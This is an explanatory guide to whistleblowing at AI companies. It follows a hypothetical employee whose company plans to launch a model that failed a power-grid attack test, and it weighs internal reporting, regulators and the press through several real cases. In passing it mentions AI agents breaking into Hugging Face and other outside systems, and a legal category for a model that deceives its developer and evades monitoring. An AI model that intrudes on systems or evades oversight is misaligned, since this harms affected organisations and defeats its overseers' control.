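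OpenAI later ran its new monitoring tools on a replay of the break-in, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, so better monitoring might have prevented it. But OpenAI ran this test already knowing what had happened, and the two employees may have asked for something different.

The way a company treats the person who made the report can also be a sign that internal reporting has failed. If Ines loses access to the launch log the day after she complains, the reason may be innocent, such as a routine change of permissions. She should ask for the reason in writing, add it to her dated notes and tell her lawyer.

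### Evidence from other industries

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, is the best-known large study of internal reporting systems. It uses a hotline provider's data on well over a million reports from staff at roughly a thousand US public companies.

Companies whose staff used the internal reporting system more had fewer legal problems later. A one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the difference between an average company and one with unusually many reports, was associated with about 7% fewer lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over the next three years. Stubben and Welch interpret this to mean that a large number of reports can be a sign of a healthy company rather than a troubled one.

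The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because managers who listen to their staff may receive more reports and also treat customers and employees better in other ways. Many hotline reports concern ordinary workplace matters such as harassment, theft or a manager's conduct, which a compliance team can investigate without understanding neural networks.

Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety. If a company released a dangerous model and nobody misused it, there would be no victims to sue the company. Catastrophes would be too rare for three years of data from a handful of AI companies to show whether internal reports made them less likely. The study is good evidence that an AI company should want its staff to use a reporting channel, but much weaker evidence that Ines's report will change the launch. The figures on lawsuits also don't show what happened to the people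 who reported.

### Arguments for and against starting inside

An internal report is quick to make and easy to withdraw, and it makes most sense when the concern depends on technical context. The safety team already knows what the power-grid test measures and could show Ines a second result within an hour. The report also creates a record that the company knew about the danger, which could later help a regulator if the company does nothing.

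One argument against reporting internally first is that the employer learns, or can guess, who is worried. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone doesn't show this. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally and companies retaliate against internal and external whistleblowers at the same rate, 95% of retaliation cases will involve internal whistleblowers. To compare the risks, researchers would also need to know how many people used each route without suffering retaliation.

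Conflicts of interest are a stronger objection to reporting internally. The executives who would have to delay the launch also answer for the company's revenue, and the compliance team works for the same company. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. AIWI adds that in the United States, a promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires, because standard employment contracts usually let the employer dismiss staff at will.

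An internal report can also warn the people responsible. An executive who had hidden a failed test could restrict access to the log, or have someone write a more reassuring summary, before an investigator got involved. This risk is serious when the concern is fraud or a cover-up. It is smaller for Ines, because she has already asked the launch owner about the test and has no evidence that anyone is hiding it.

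### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or most important research secrets.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers Aschenbrenner's account of what followed. Aschenbrenner said he first shared the memo with colleagues and some of the leadership. He said that after a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members, and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so.

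OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked a document about future safety and security measures to three outside researchers. According to him, asking outsiders for feedback in this way was normal at OpenAI at the time, and he had removed sensitive details first. He also said the company told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned.

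An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

The accounts conflict over the memo, but both agree that he shared a document with outsiders. OpenAI might have considered that a real breach and still punished him more harshly because the memo had annoyed its leaders. This could matter in court, because a whistleblower in California needs to show only that a report contributed to the punishment. But he would first have had to show that the memo was a protected disclosure. SB 53 did not exist yet, and weak security is not necessarily illegal.

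Aschenbrenner says his managers saw writing to the board as a breach in itself, though employees may assume it is just the last step of internal escalation. OpenAI's present policy lets Compliance take a safety concern to the board's committee, but AIWI found nothing in the policy about how employees could reach the committee directly. If Ines wanted directors to see her report, she could ask Compliance in writing to forward it. If Compliance refused, she should speak to her lawyer before writing to a director herself.

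### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI had given two outside AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to internal records about the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for their investigation, and Balesni helped to investigate the break-in for OpenAI. Wang managed programmes for the safety team.

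The three described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said the company blamed his communication with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any and called the stated reason a pretext.

In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI told Wang she had accessed an executive's email. Wang's explanation, which did not concern evaluators, was that the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not finished removing it.

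OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the specific violations.

Constantin later wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, with disappearing messages switched on. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), from the Free Press Journal, reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In their letter, they also denied telling The Information about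 problems with monitoring the Astra model. Chan reported that, according to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people who care about privacy use them routinely. But an employee who uses them could break OpenAI's policy without revealing any secrets, because it lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Once the messages are gone, an employee who shared nothing confidential may also be unable to prove it.

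The hardest question is where approved work with an evaluator ended and mishandling of information began. Suppose a METR investigator asked Korbak how OpenAI monitored the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Answering was presumably his job. If the same conversation turned to the design of an unreleased model, his permission might not have covered that, even though he was talking to the same person about the same general risk. Neither side has published the messages or the rules Korbak had to follow, so outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened.

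The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November for its answers.

The researchers addressed their own letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. Even if OpenAI had good reasons to fire all three, colleagues who don't know those reasons may stop having conversations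 that the company would have allowed.

### Talking to outside evaluators safely

OpenAI has written that outside assessors help protect against "self-confirmation", the tendency of a company's own staff to find what they expect. This works only if employees can answer the assessors' questions frankly. But assessors are a poor substitute for a regulator, because they usually work under an agreement with the company that may restrict what they can tell anyone else, and because SB 53 does not list them among the people who can receive a protected report.

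Suppose Ines's company asks METR to examine the power-grid test and names her as a contact. Before the first call, she should ask for a written list of the systems and documents she may discuss. She should use the company's approved accounts and keep disappearing messages turned off. If METR asks about anything not on the list, she can forward the question to whoever manages the agreement and tell METR she has done so. This will slow her down slightly but leave a record of what the company allowed.

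If she finds that the company has not told METR about the failed test, she can report the omission to Compliance and ask it to confirm by a certain date that METR has the result. She shouldn't send the log herself. Tom can similarly ask his manager at the testing firm to include the failed test in the firm's written report to the AI company, so that the safety team gets the result without his sending Ines anything privately.

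## Reporting to a regulator or legislature

On Friday, Ines's manager replies that "the right people are aware". She asks who will decide and when. On Monday he tells her that the safety committee will discuss the test at its next meeting, a week after the launch. Her internal report has failed to get the test discussed before the launch, which is now 18 days away, so she and her lawyer start to consider reporting to a public authority.

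Officials can demand documents that the company would never show Ines, including the result of any second test, and they can do so without telling the public. But each authority enforces particular laws, and legislators wrote most of those laws to address problems other than dangerous AI models.

### Matching the concern to an authority

| Authority | Concern that fits | What it can do | Main limit |
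|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | A breach of SB 53, such as ignoring a published safety framework | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | No clear power over a lawful danger |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A safety incident the company has not reported | Record it and pass it on | No clear power to make a company change anything |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Misleading investors; agreements that stop staff from contacting the SEC | Subpoena documents, seek fines and court orders | Does not regulate the safety of models |
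| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Misleading or unfairly harming consumers | Demand documents, seek orders against the practice | Needs a consumer harm or a misleading claim |
| Product regulators | A dangerous car, medical device or other regulated product | Order a recall, in many industries | No power outside their own products |
| EU AI Office | A breach of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Test the model, demand fixes, impose fines | Covers only models on the EU market |
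| Congress | A danger that existing law doesn't cover | Hold hearings, subpoena documents, pass laws | Cannot delay a launch without a new law |

California's Attorney General is the best official for Ines to report to, because her company promised in its framework to hold back any model that fails the power-grid test. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, so the fine alone might not change a launch date. A court order could, and California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General ask a judge to stop an unlawful business practice. Ines's lawyer could suggest using that law here, though a judge might not act in time.

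Officials may first have to establish that SB 53 applies to the company. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known developer large enough for all of the law's duties to apply. Ines's lawyer can help by explaining why her employer exceeds the thresholds for computing power and revenue.

The Attorney General is much less useful if the launch is dangerous but legal, because LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene without a violation. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a lawful catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, even though the office may be unable to act on it. LawAI also wrote that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over such risks.

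#### The Office of Emergency Services

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them too, though the office is not an AI regulator. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company.

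The office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, so it probably couldn't order a second test or a later launch date. It can pass a report to somebody more powerful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies as possible recipients.

Ines's failed test is probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed. The main exception to the need for harm is a model that deceives its developer. If the model had evaded the company's monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially increased a catastrophic risk by doing so, the company would have to report it even if no harm followed. An employee who reasonably believed that the company had not reported it could then report that failure as a violation.

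LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that incident reports and covered employees' reports are both exempt from California's public records law. A journalist therefore can't use that law to obtain a report with Ines's name on it, but the public may also never learn that anyone reported a problem.

#### Federal agencies and Congress

If the company repeated its promise about failed tests to investors, the SEC could compare that statement with the launch log. The FTC could do the same if the company made the promise to customers. Officials would have to decide whether the statement was true, which is easier for a lawyer than judging whether the model is safe.

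Debevoise reports that the SEC created a unit in February 2025 to pursue fraud involving AI and other new technologies. By late March 2026, though, the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its chairman, Paul Atkins.

Congress is a suitable place to raise a concern about gaps in the law. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. A committee can subpoena a company's records, but a letter from individual members has no legal force, so OpenAI could have declined to answer the 20 House Democrats who asked about its dismissals. Ines couldn't be sure that SB 53 would protect a private letter to a senator, so her lawyer should arrange any contact with a committee.

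#### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the most direct power over models. It can evaluate them, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions, according to Latvijas Banka's *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Office will use them.

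An employee reporting to the EU AI Office should use its whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports, rather than the general complaint form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the general form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain most of the duties for general-purpose models. The form also requires users to identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

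### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that in July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's nondisclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower law by stopping staff from warning regulators about serious AI risks. No agency regulated those risks as such, but the SEC enforced a rule against agreements that keep people from contacting it. Officials could check the complaint by reading the agreements.

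Five senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same month. They asked him to confirm that the company had removed any terms it could use to penalise employees for raising concerns, and to explain how it was meeting its safety commitments. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman about possible SEC investigations, changes to the agreements, and the number of employees who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities.

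More than two years later, the SEC has not publicly disclosed any action. This is weak evidence that it ignored the complaint, because its investigations are normally confidential and staff may have investigated and closed the matter. But without a public outcome, other employees still don't know whether the SEC thought the agreements were illegal.

OpenAI had already promised in May, after press coverage, to drop its non-disparagement terms, so the complaint can't explain that change either. AIWI says the wider case influenced SB 53 and Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, but acknowledges elsewhere that the direct link between Daniel Kokotajlo's disclosures and these policies is unknown. The complaint may well have helped to interest Grassley, but it came weeks after an open letter and extensive publicity about the same agreements.

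### Preparing a report

Ines first has to decide who will learn her name. If she gives it to officials in confidence, they can phone her with questions. If her lawyer sends the report without naming her, officials can send questions to the lawyer, which is slower. The SEC requires anonymous whistleblowers to use a lawyer to be eligible for an award. Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through both lawyers and an online platform.

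Anonymity would protect Ines less than it would have a month ago, because she has already complained to her manager about the power-grid test and he will probably guess who prompted any official question about it. Putting her name on the report would also make it easier to prove what she reported, and when, if she later sues for retaliation. With 18 days left, she would probably do best to give officials her name and ask them to keep it from the company.

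The SEC looks for "specific, timely and credible" information, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, and that is a reasonable standard for other authorities too. Ines's report to the Attorney General might begin:

> My employer plans to release a new model in 18 days. Its published safety framework requires it to hold back any model that fails a test of attacks on power-grid controls. The launch log records that this model failed. I have found no repeat test, and my manager says the safety committee will not discuss the result until after the launch. The head of the safety team can tell you whether anyone has repeated the test.

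An official could check every sentence without understanding neural networks. Ines can then explain in a few lines what the test measures and what counts as a failure, and attach the public framework. She should say what she saw herself and what she heard from others. Her lawyer should decide whether to include the log, with the model's instructions for attacking a grid removed.

Whistleblowers don't have to report internally before going to the SEC, but the SEC may increase an award if they used an internal channel. It may reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025.

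An internal report can also lead the company to approach the authorities itself. The US Justice Department presumes that it won't prosecute companies that promptly report their own misconduct. Debevoise explains that a company can still qualify if a whistleblower reports to the department first, provided the company reports within 120 days of the internal complaint and meets the programme's other conditions. This matters only if the company may have committed a federal crime, and nothing Ines has seen suggests that.

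### Acknowledgement, feedback and investigation

The EU AI Office publishes a timetable for dealing with reports. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives these limits:

| Step | Time limit | If Ines worked in Dublin and reported on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of receipt | 7 working days | Nine days before the launch |
| Decision on whether the Office is competent to handle the case | 14 working days | The day of the launch |
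| Feedback on follow-up | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | About ten weeks after the launch, or five months |

These are maximum times, and officials could move faster if Ines marked the report as urgent and put the launch date in the first sentence. Feedback means the Office tells her what it has done or plans to do, so she could receive it long before an investigation ends.

People with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors such as Tom, can use the tool. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. An anonymous reporter should check it often, because officials may have no other way to ask what a test result means.

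AIWI's guide to the channel advises insiders to find a lawyer before they contact the Office. Legal advice is particularly important for people in California, because the federal immunity for trade secrets doesn't cover reports to foreign officials. The guide's statement that the Office "will investigate and rectify any breaches" is too strong. The Office has the power to do so, but it can decide that a report is outside its remit or that the evidence is too weak.

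American authorities offer Ines no comparable timetable. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline refers callers to the responsible government body, and it may not be obvious which body that is for frontier AI. A written report to the Attorney General that cites SB 53 is less likely to end up with the wrong one. SEC staff generally can't tell a whistleblower whether they have opened an investigation, so Ines couldn't tell from months of silence whether they had.

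If an investigation begins, the whistleblower may have a lot of work to do. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one who helped staff understand complicated transactions, identify key witnesses and documents, and prepare subpoenas. Ines could help the Attorney General's lawyers in a similar way by telling them which team runs the power-grid test and where it stores the results. That would partly make up for their lack of AI expertise, though they would depend on her interpretation of evidence she only partly understands.

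### How many tips lead to action

The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. In fiscal 2025 it received about 27,000 and gave awards to 48. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the number of awards rose to 65 in the year to September 2026, and that their total value rose from about $60 million to more than $158 million.

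Two people sent over 14,000 of the tips the SEC received in 2024 and about 12,000 of those it received in 2025. Excluding their tips, the total rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000, or by more than a third, while the published total grew by 8%. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* found that tips from everyone else had been flat between 2023 and 2024.

The ratio of 48 people to 27,000 tips, fewer than one in 500, greatly understates the share of tips that are useful, because the SEC pays awards only when a successful case produces sanctions of more than $1 million. If Ines correctly reported an illegal confidentiality agreement and the SEC fined her company $900,000, she would not appear in the award figures. She also wouldn't appear if the company corrected the agreement after a phone call from the SEC.

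The SEC also refused awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025. Reasons it can give for a refusal include that staff never used the information, that they had already asked the person about the subject, or that the person had not sent the original information to the SEC. In the last two cases, the tip could still have been accurate. Awards often come years after the tip, so the 48 people and the 27,000 tips mostly belong to different investigations. Even an award doesn't guarantee payment. The whistleblower who helped with the subpoenas had received nothing by the time of the award because the SEC had collected no money in the case.

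The number of cases the SEC can bring is a better measure of its capacity. Orrick (2026), another law firm, reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025. The SEC (2026) filed 235 standalone enforcement actions the following year, or one for every 229 of those reports. Some of the reports are duplicates and many are probably worthless, but plenty of sound ones must also lead to no enforcement action. The total number of enforcement actions fell by 22% in fiscal 2026, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*.

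No public figures seem to exist yet on how many AI employees have reported to California or the AI Office. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information on safety incidents each year. This will show how often companies and the public report incidents, but not how often an employee's warning prevented one.

### Lukasz Krupski and Tesla

The case of Lukasz Krupski, who worked for Tesla in Norway, shows what an established safety regulator can do. According to AIWI, his warnings to American officials helped bring about a recall of two million vehicles and prompted federal investigations into self-driving technology. Tesla announced the recall in December 2023 to add stronger controls and warnings to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

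The history of the recall doesn't support giving Krupski the main credit. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had opened the investigation behind it in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, so it had crash evidence of its own. Krupski also gave a large set of internal files to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which began reporting on them in May 2023, so the effect of his reports to officials is hard to separate from the effect of the publicity. He may have strengthened the regulator's case or made it more urgent, but there is no good evidence that the recall depended on him.

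The harm to him is clearer. AIWI reports that Tesla put him under surveillance and imposed sanctions on him after he raised safety concerns. He brought and won two legal cases, but received only about £10,000 and is still unemployed. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask Tesla for its account. In AIWI's account, this treatment followed concerns he raised at work, so the case is poor evidence that going to a regulator is more dangerous than reporting internally.

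The regulator in Krupski's case had engineers, crash reports and the power to order a recall. A US official who received Ines's report would have a log entry to interpret, no victims to interview, and no general power to recall an AI model. The precedent is therefore much less encouraging for her than for someone who reports a dangerous car.

### Reporting 18 days before a launch

The Attorney General probably couldn't finish an investigation before the launch, but a letter from one official could be enough. If the official asked the company's chief lawyer whether anyone had repeated the power-grid test, the executives would have to prepare an answer, and leaving the question until after the launch would become much riskier for them. Ines's lawyer should therefore phone the office as well as write, give the launch date at once, and ask which official will read the report.

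The letter might also have no effect. An official without technical advice could accept a confident reply that the test was unreliable, or decide that the company hasn't broken the law until it releases the model. LawAI recommends that the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services get access to specialists who can evaluate such claims. Until then, Ines can make a bad decision less likely by suggesting a question whose answer can be checked, such as when the second test was run and what the result was.

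Her report still seems worth making. The evidence points to a broken legal duty, the law protects disclosures to this recipient, and the information stays with officials. The argument for reporting would be much weaker if her lawyer had found nothing in the framework about failed tests, because she would then be asking for a ruling on a disagreement about risk from an official who has no clear power to give one.

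She should keep asking for the second test inside the company while she waits, because the safety team can still produce it faster than anyone else. If neither the team nor the Attorney General's office has answered her by the end of next week, she will have seven days left and will be more tempted to call a newspaper.

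## Going to the press or the public

By the second Friday, neither the safety team nor the Attorney General's office has answered Ines. She has seven days left, and she has the phone number of a reporter who covers AI.

Executives may find a reporter harder to ignore than an engineer, because a reporter can print that they declined to comment. But by going public, Ines would give up most of her legal protection and much of her control over what happened next. How much she gave up would depend on how she did it.

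### Four ways of going public

| Form | What the insider controls | What the insider loses once it is out |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous source | Which facts and documents the reporter gets | Any say over the story, and the chance to correct it openly |
| Named interview | Their own words and their answers to follow-up questions | Their anonymity, and any control over the headline or the choice of quotes |
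| Open letter | The text and the date, jointly with the other signatories | The chance to change the wording or quietly withdraw a signature |
| Public resignation | The text, the date and how much to explain | The job, and access to new information |

Suppose Ines told a newspaper only that she couldn't find a second test, and it reported that her company had skipped it. As an anonymous source, she could ask the reporter for a correction, but she couldn't correct the story publicly without revealing who she was. A named source can correct mistakes publicly, and readers can judge whether that person was in a position to know.

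An open letter spreads the risk over several people. But the signers have to agree on every sentence, which tends to make the letter general and could easily take longer than seven days.

A public resignation shows that the person is willing to give up their job over their opinion. But if Ines resigned today, she could no longer open the log to see whether anyone had repeated the test, and she could lose her visa.

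Some people criticise their company publicly and stay. Stanciuc reported that Evan Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He was giving an opinion about a risk his company already discussed in public. Ines would be revealing a confidential test result, so she can infer little from his example about how her employer would react.

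### How a reporter would check her story

A careful reporter would first confirm that Ines works where she says she does, perhaps by looking at her badge or a payslip, and then ask how she knows each part of her story. She can answer more easily because she has already separated what she saw from what she heard and what she guessed.

The next step is to find documents or other people who can confirm it. A colleague could confirm only what is in the log. Tom would be a much better second source, though he would be taking at least as big a legal risk as Ines.

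Before publishing, reporters normally ask the company for comment. If the safety team has in fact repeated the test and the model passed, the reporter will probably find out then and may drop the story. The company also learns from the request that somebody has talked, and Ines's manager may suspect her before anything is published.

### Where source protection ends

Before Ines gives a reporter any information, the two should agree on how the newspaper may use it. "On the record" means the newspaper can print her name. "On background" usually means it can use what she says but must describe her vaguely, for example as a person familiar with the matter. "Off the record" usually means it can't publish what she says. Newsrooms define these terms differently, and a reporter may refuse to apply them to something she has already said. An editor will often learn her name too.

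California law generally prevents judges from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source. Protection is weaker in federal criminal investigations. In Branzburg v. Hayes (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury.

These rules limit what a court can force a journalist to reveal, but they don't stop an employer from searching its own systems. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases, describes how OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT that could read internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles containing leaked information, and it compared them with internal material to work out who had access to that information. The account comes from one anonymous source who spoke to The Information in February 2026.

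Such a search shows who could have leaked, but it doesn't prove who did. If a newspaper printed a sentence from the launch log, the search would give Ines's company the same fifteen names as the access records. A search across every message might shorten the list by showing who had recently complained about the test, but it could also cast suspicion on a colleague who had complained and never spoken to a reporter.

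Ines should therefore speak to her lawyer before contacting a reporter, and keep any contact off her work laptop and accounts. She should also be careful about using a chatbot to help write her message. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* reports that more and more people who come to the organisation for support have used AI tools to write even their first emails and case summaries, which could have legal consequences and expose sensitive information. In Ines's case, the draft might end up on her own employer's servers.

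Publishing the story herself would give her less protection, because no reporter would have promised to keep her name secret. Writing to a campaign group is also risky. According to AIWI, OpenAI sent subpoenas to more than seven non-profits in 2025, demanding, among other things, their communications about Elon Musk and their discussions of SB 53. Demands that broad could cover a message from an insider.

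### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He did not mention that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

He revealed this in a comment on 11 May, according to AIWI. By refusing, he had risked vested equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets later estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, that he wasn't yet sure what he would say, and that media attention scared him a bit.

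On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement. Willison (2024) quoted the main passage on his blog the same day. The agreement forbade former staff from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a statement saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known its exit documents contained a provision for doing so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the statement.

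Vox's second report, published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of leaked documents, according to Gizmodo. Some showed that OpenAI had given departing staff as little as a week to decide. Business Insider described one document, dated 10 April 2023, that Altman had signed. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the provision, but without the documents readers would have had only his word.

The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The exceptions were people to whom OpenAI had made the same promise. The company also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement. These announcements came six days after the first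 Vox report.

#### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

Vox had the agreement, so OpenAI could not plausibly deny the story. Readers needed no technical knowledge to see what was wrong with threatening to reclaim pay that people had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI could also fix most of the problem by sending a message, without delaying a product or revealing a secret.

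It probably also mattered that every current employee could expect to leave one day and face the same choice, so the company risked losing the trust of the staff it most wanted to keep. Some of that damage lasted. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov, who had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew.

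How many people the reversal freed is less clear. More than 500 may have signed, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, and only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The company may still have kept its promise to the rest, since most people have no reason to announce their release. The reversal spread to Anthropic, which began removing similar terms from its severance agreements on 1 June and later said it would not enforce the old ones. But no law had changed, so another company could still offer its staff an equally broad agreement.

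#### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. Of the seven who signed by name, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

The letter asked AI companies to:

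- stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism;
- create anonymous ways to report concerns;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous Integrity Line, which was about two months old, and its new Safety and Security Committee. Google did not respond to reporters.

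OpenAI had already promised to drop its non-disparagement terms, and it could argue that the hotline met the second demand. An outsider can't easily check whether a company has a culture of open criticism. The last demand would be much harder for a company to accept, because it would mean tolerating some leaks of confidential information.

The letter had less immediate effect on OpenAI than the Vox reports, but it may have mattered more to legislators. The expert study that California's governor commissioned before SB 53 refers to the letter's demands. The letter and the Vox reports on the exit agreements came out within three weeks of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, after the publicity, although it said the policy was older.

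### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had a far larger audience when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. Mills reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Some people must have seen it more than once, so the widely repeated figure of 100 million people may be too high.

According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such powerful AI. He did not claim that the safety work was fake. His warning was general, so even an executive who fully agreed with it could not have fixed the problem with a message to staff, as OpenAI largely did with a different problem in 2024.

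Within three days of the warning, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI. Reuters reported that the response was broader than after earlier warnings and included politicians who rarely took a strong position on AI (*‘AI could kill all humans’*, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

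Much less had changed in Congress. The House had only four more working days before the November elections, and its leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had told Reuters in July, well before the posts, that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so Coxon didn't start the bill, though he may have helped it along.

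Days after he resigned, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Later in September President Trump signed an agreement with voluntary steps for the companies. Besides the posts, the companies were under pressure because AI models had broken into outside computer systems several times that summer. OpenAI had already been preparing to test and monitor its models more strictly after one of those break-ins.

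The New York City Council held its hearing on 5 October. Three of the companies agreed to appear only after Council speaker Julie Menin warned that they could face subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Publicity may have encouraged Menin to hold the hearing, but she also needed legal power to get those three companies to appear. One bill before the Council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after a report.

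*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Menin also invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". So a general warning can make officials more willing to listen to people with specific information. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, so he could hardly have made a specific disclosure about it doing so.

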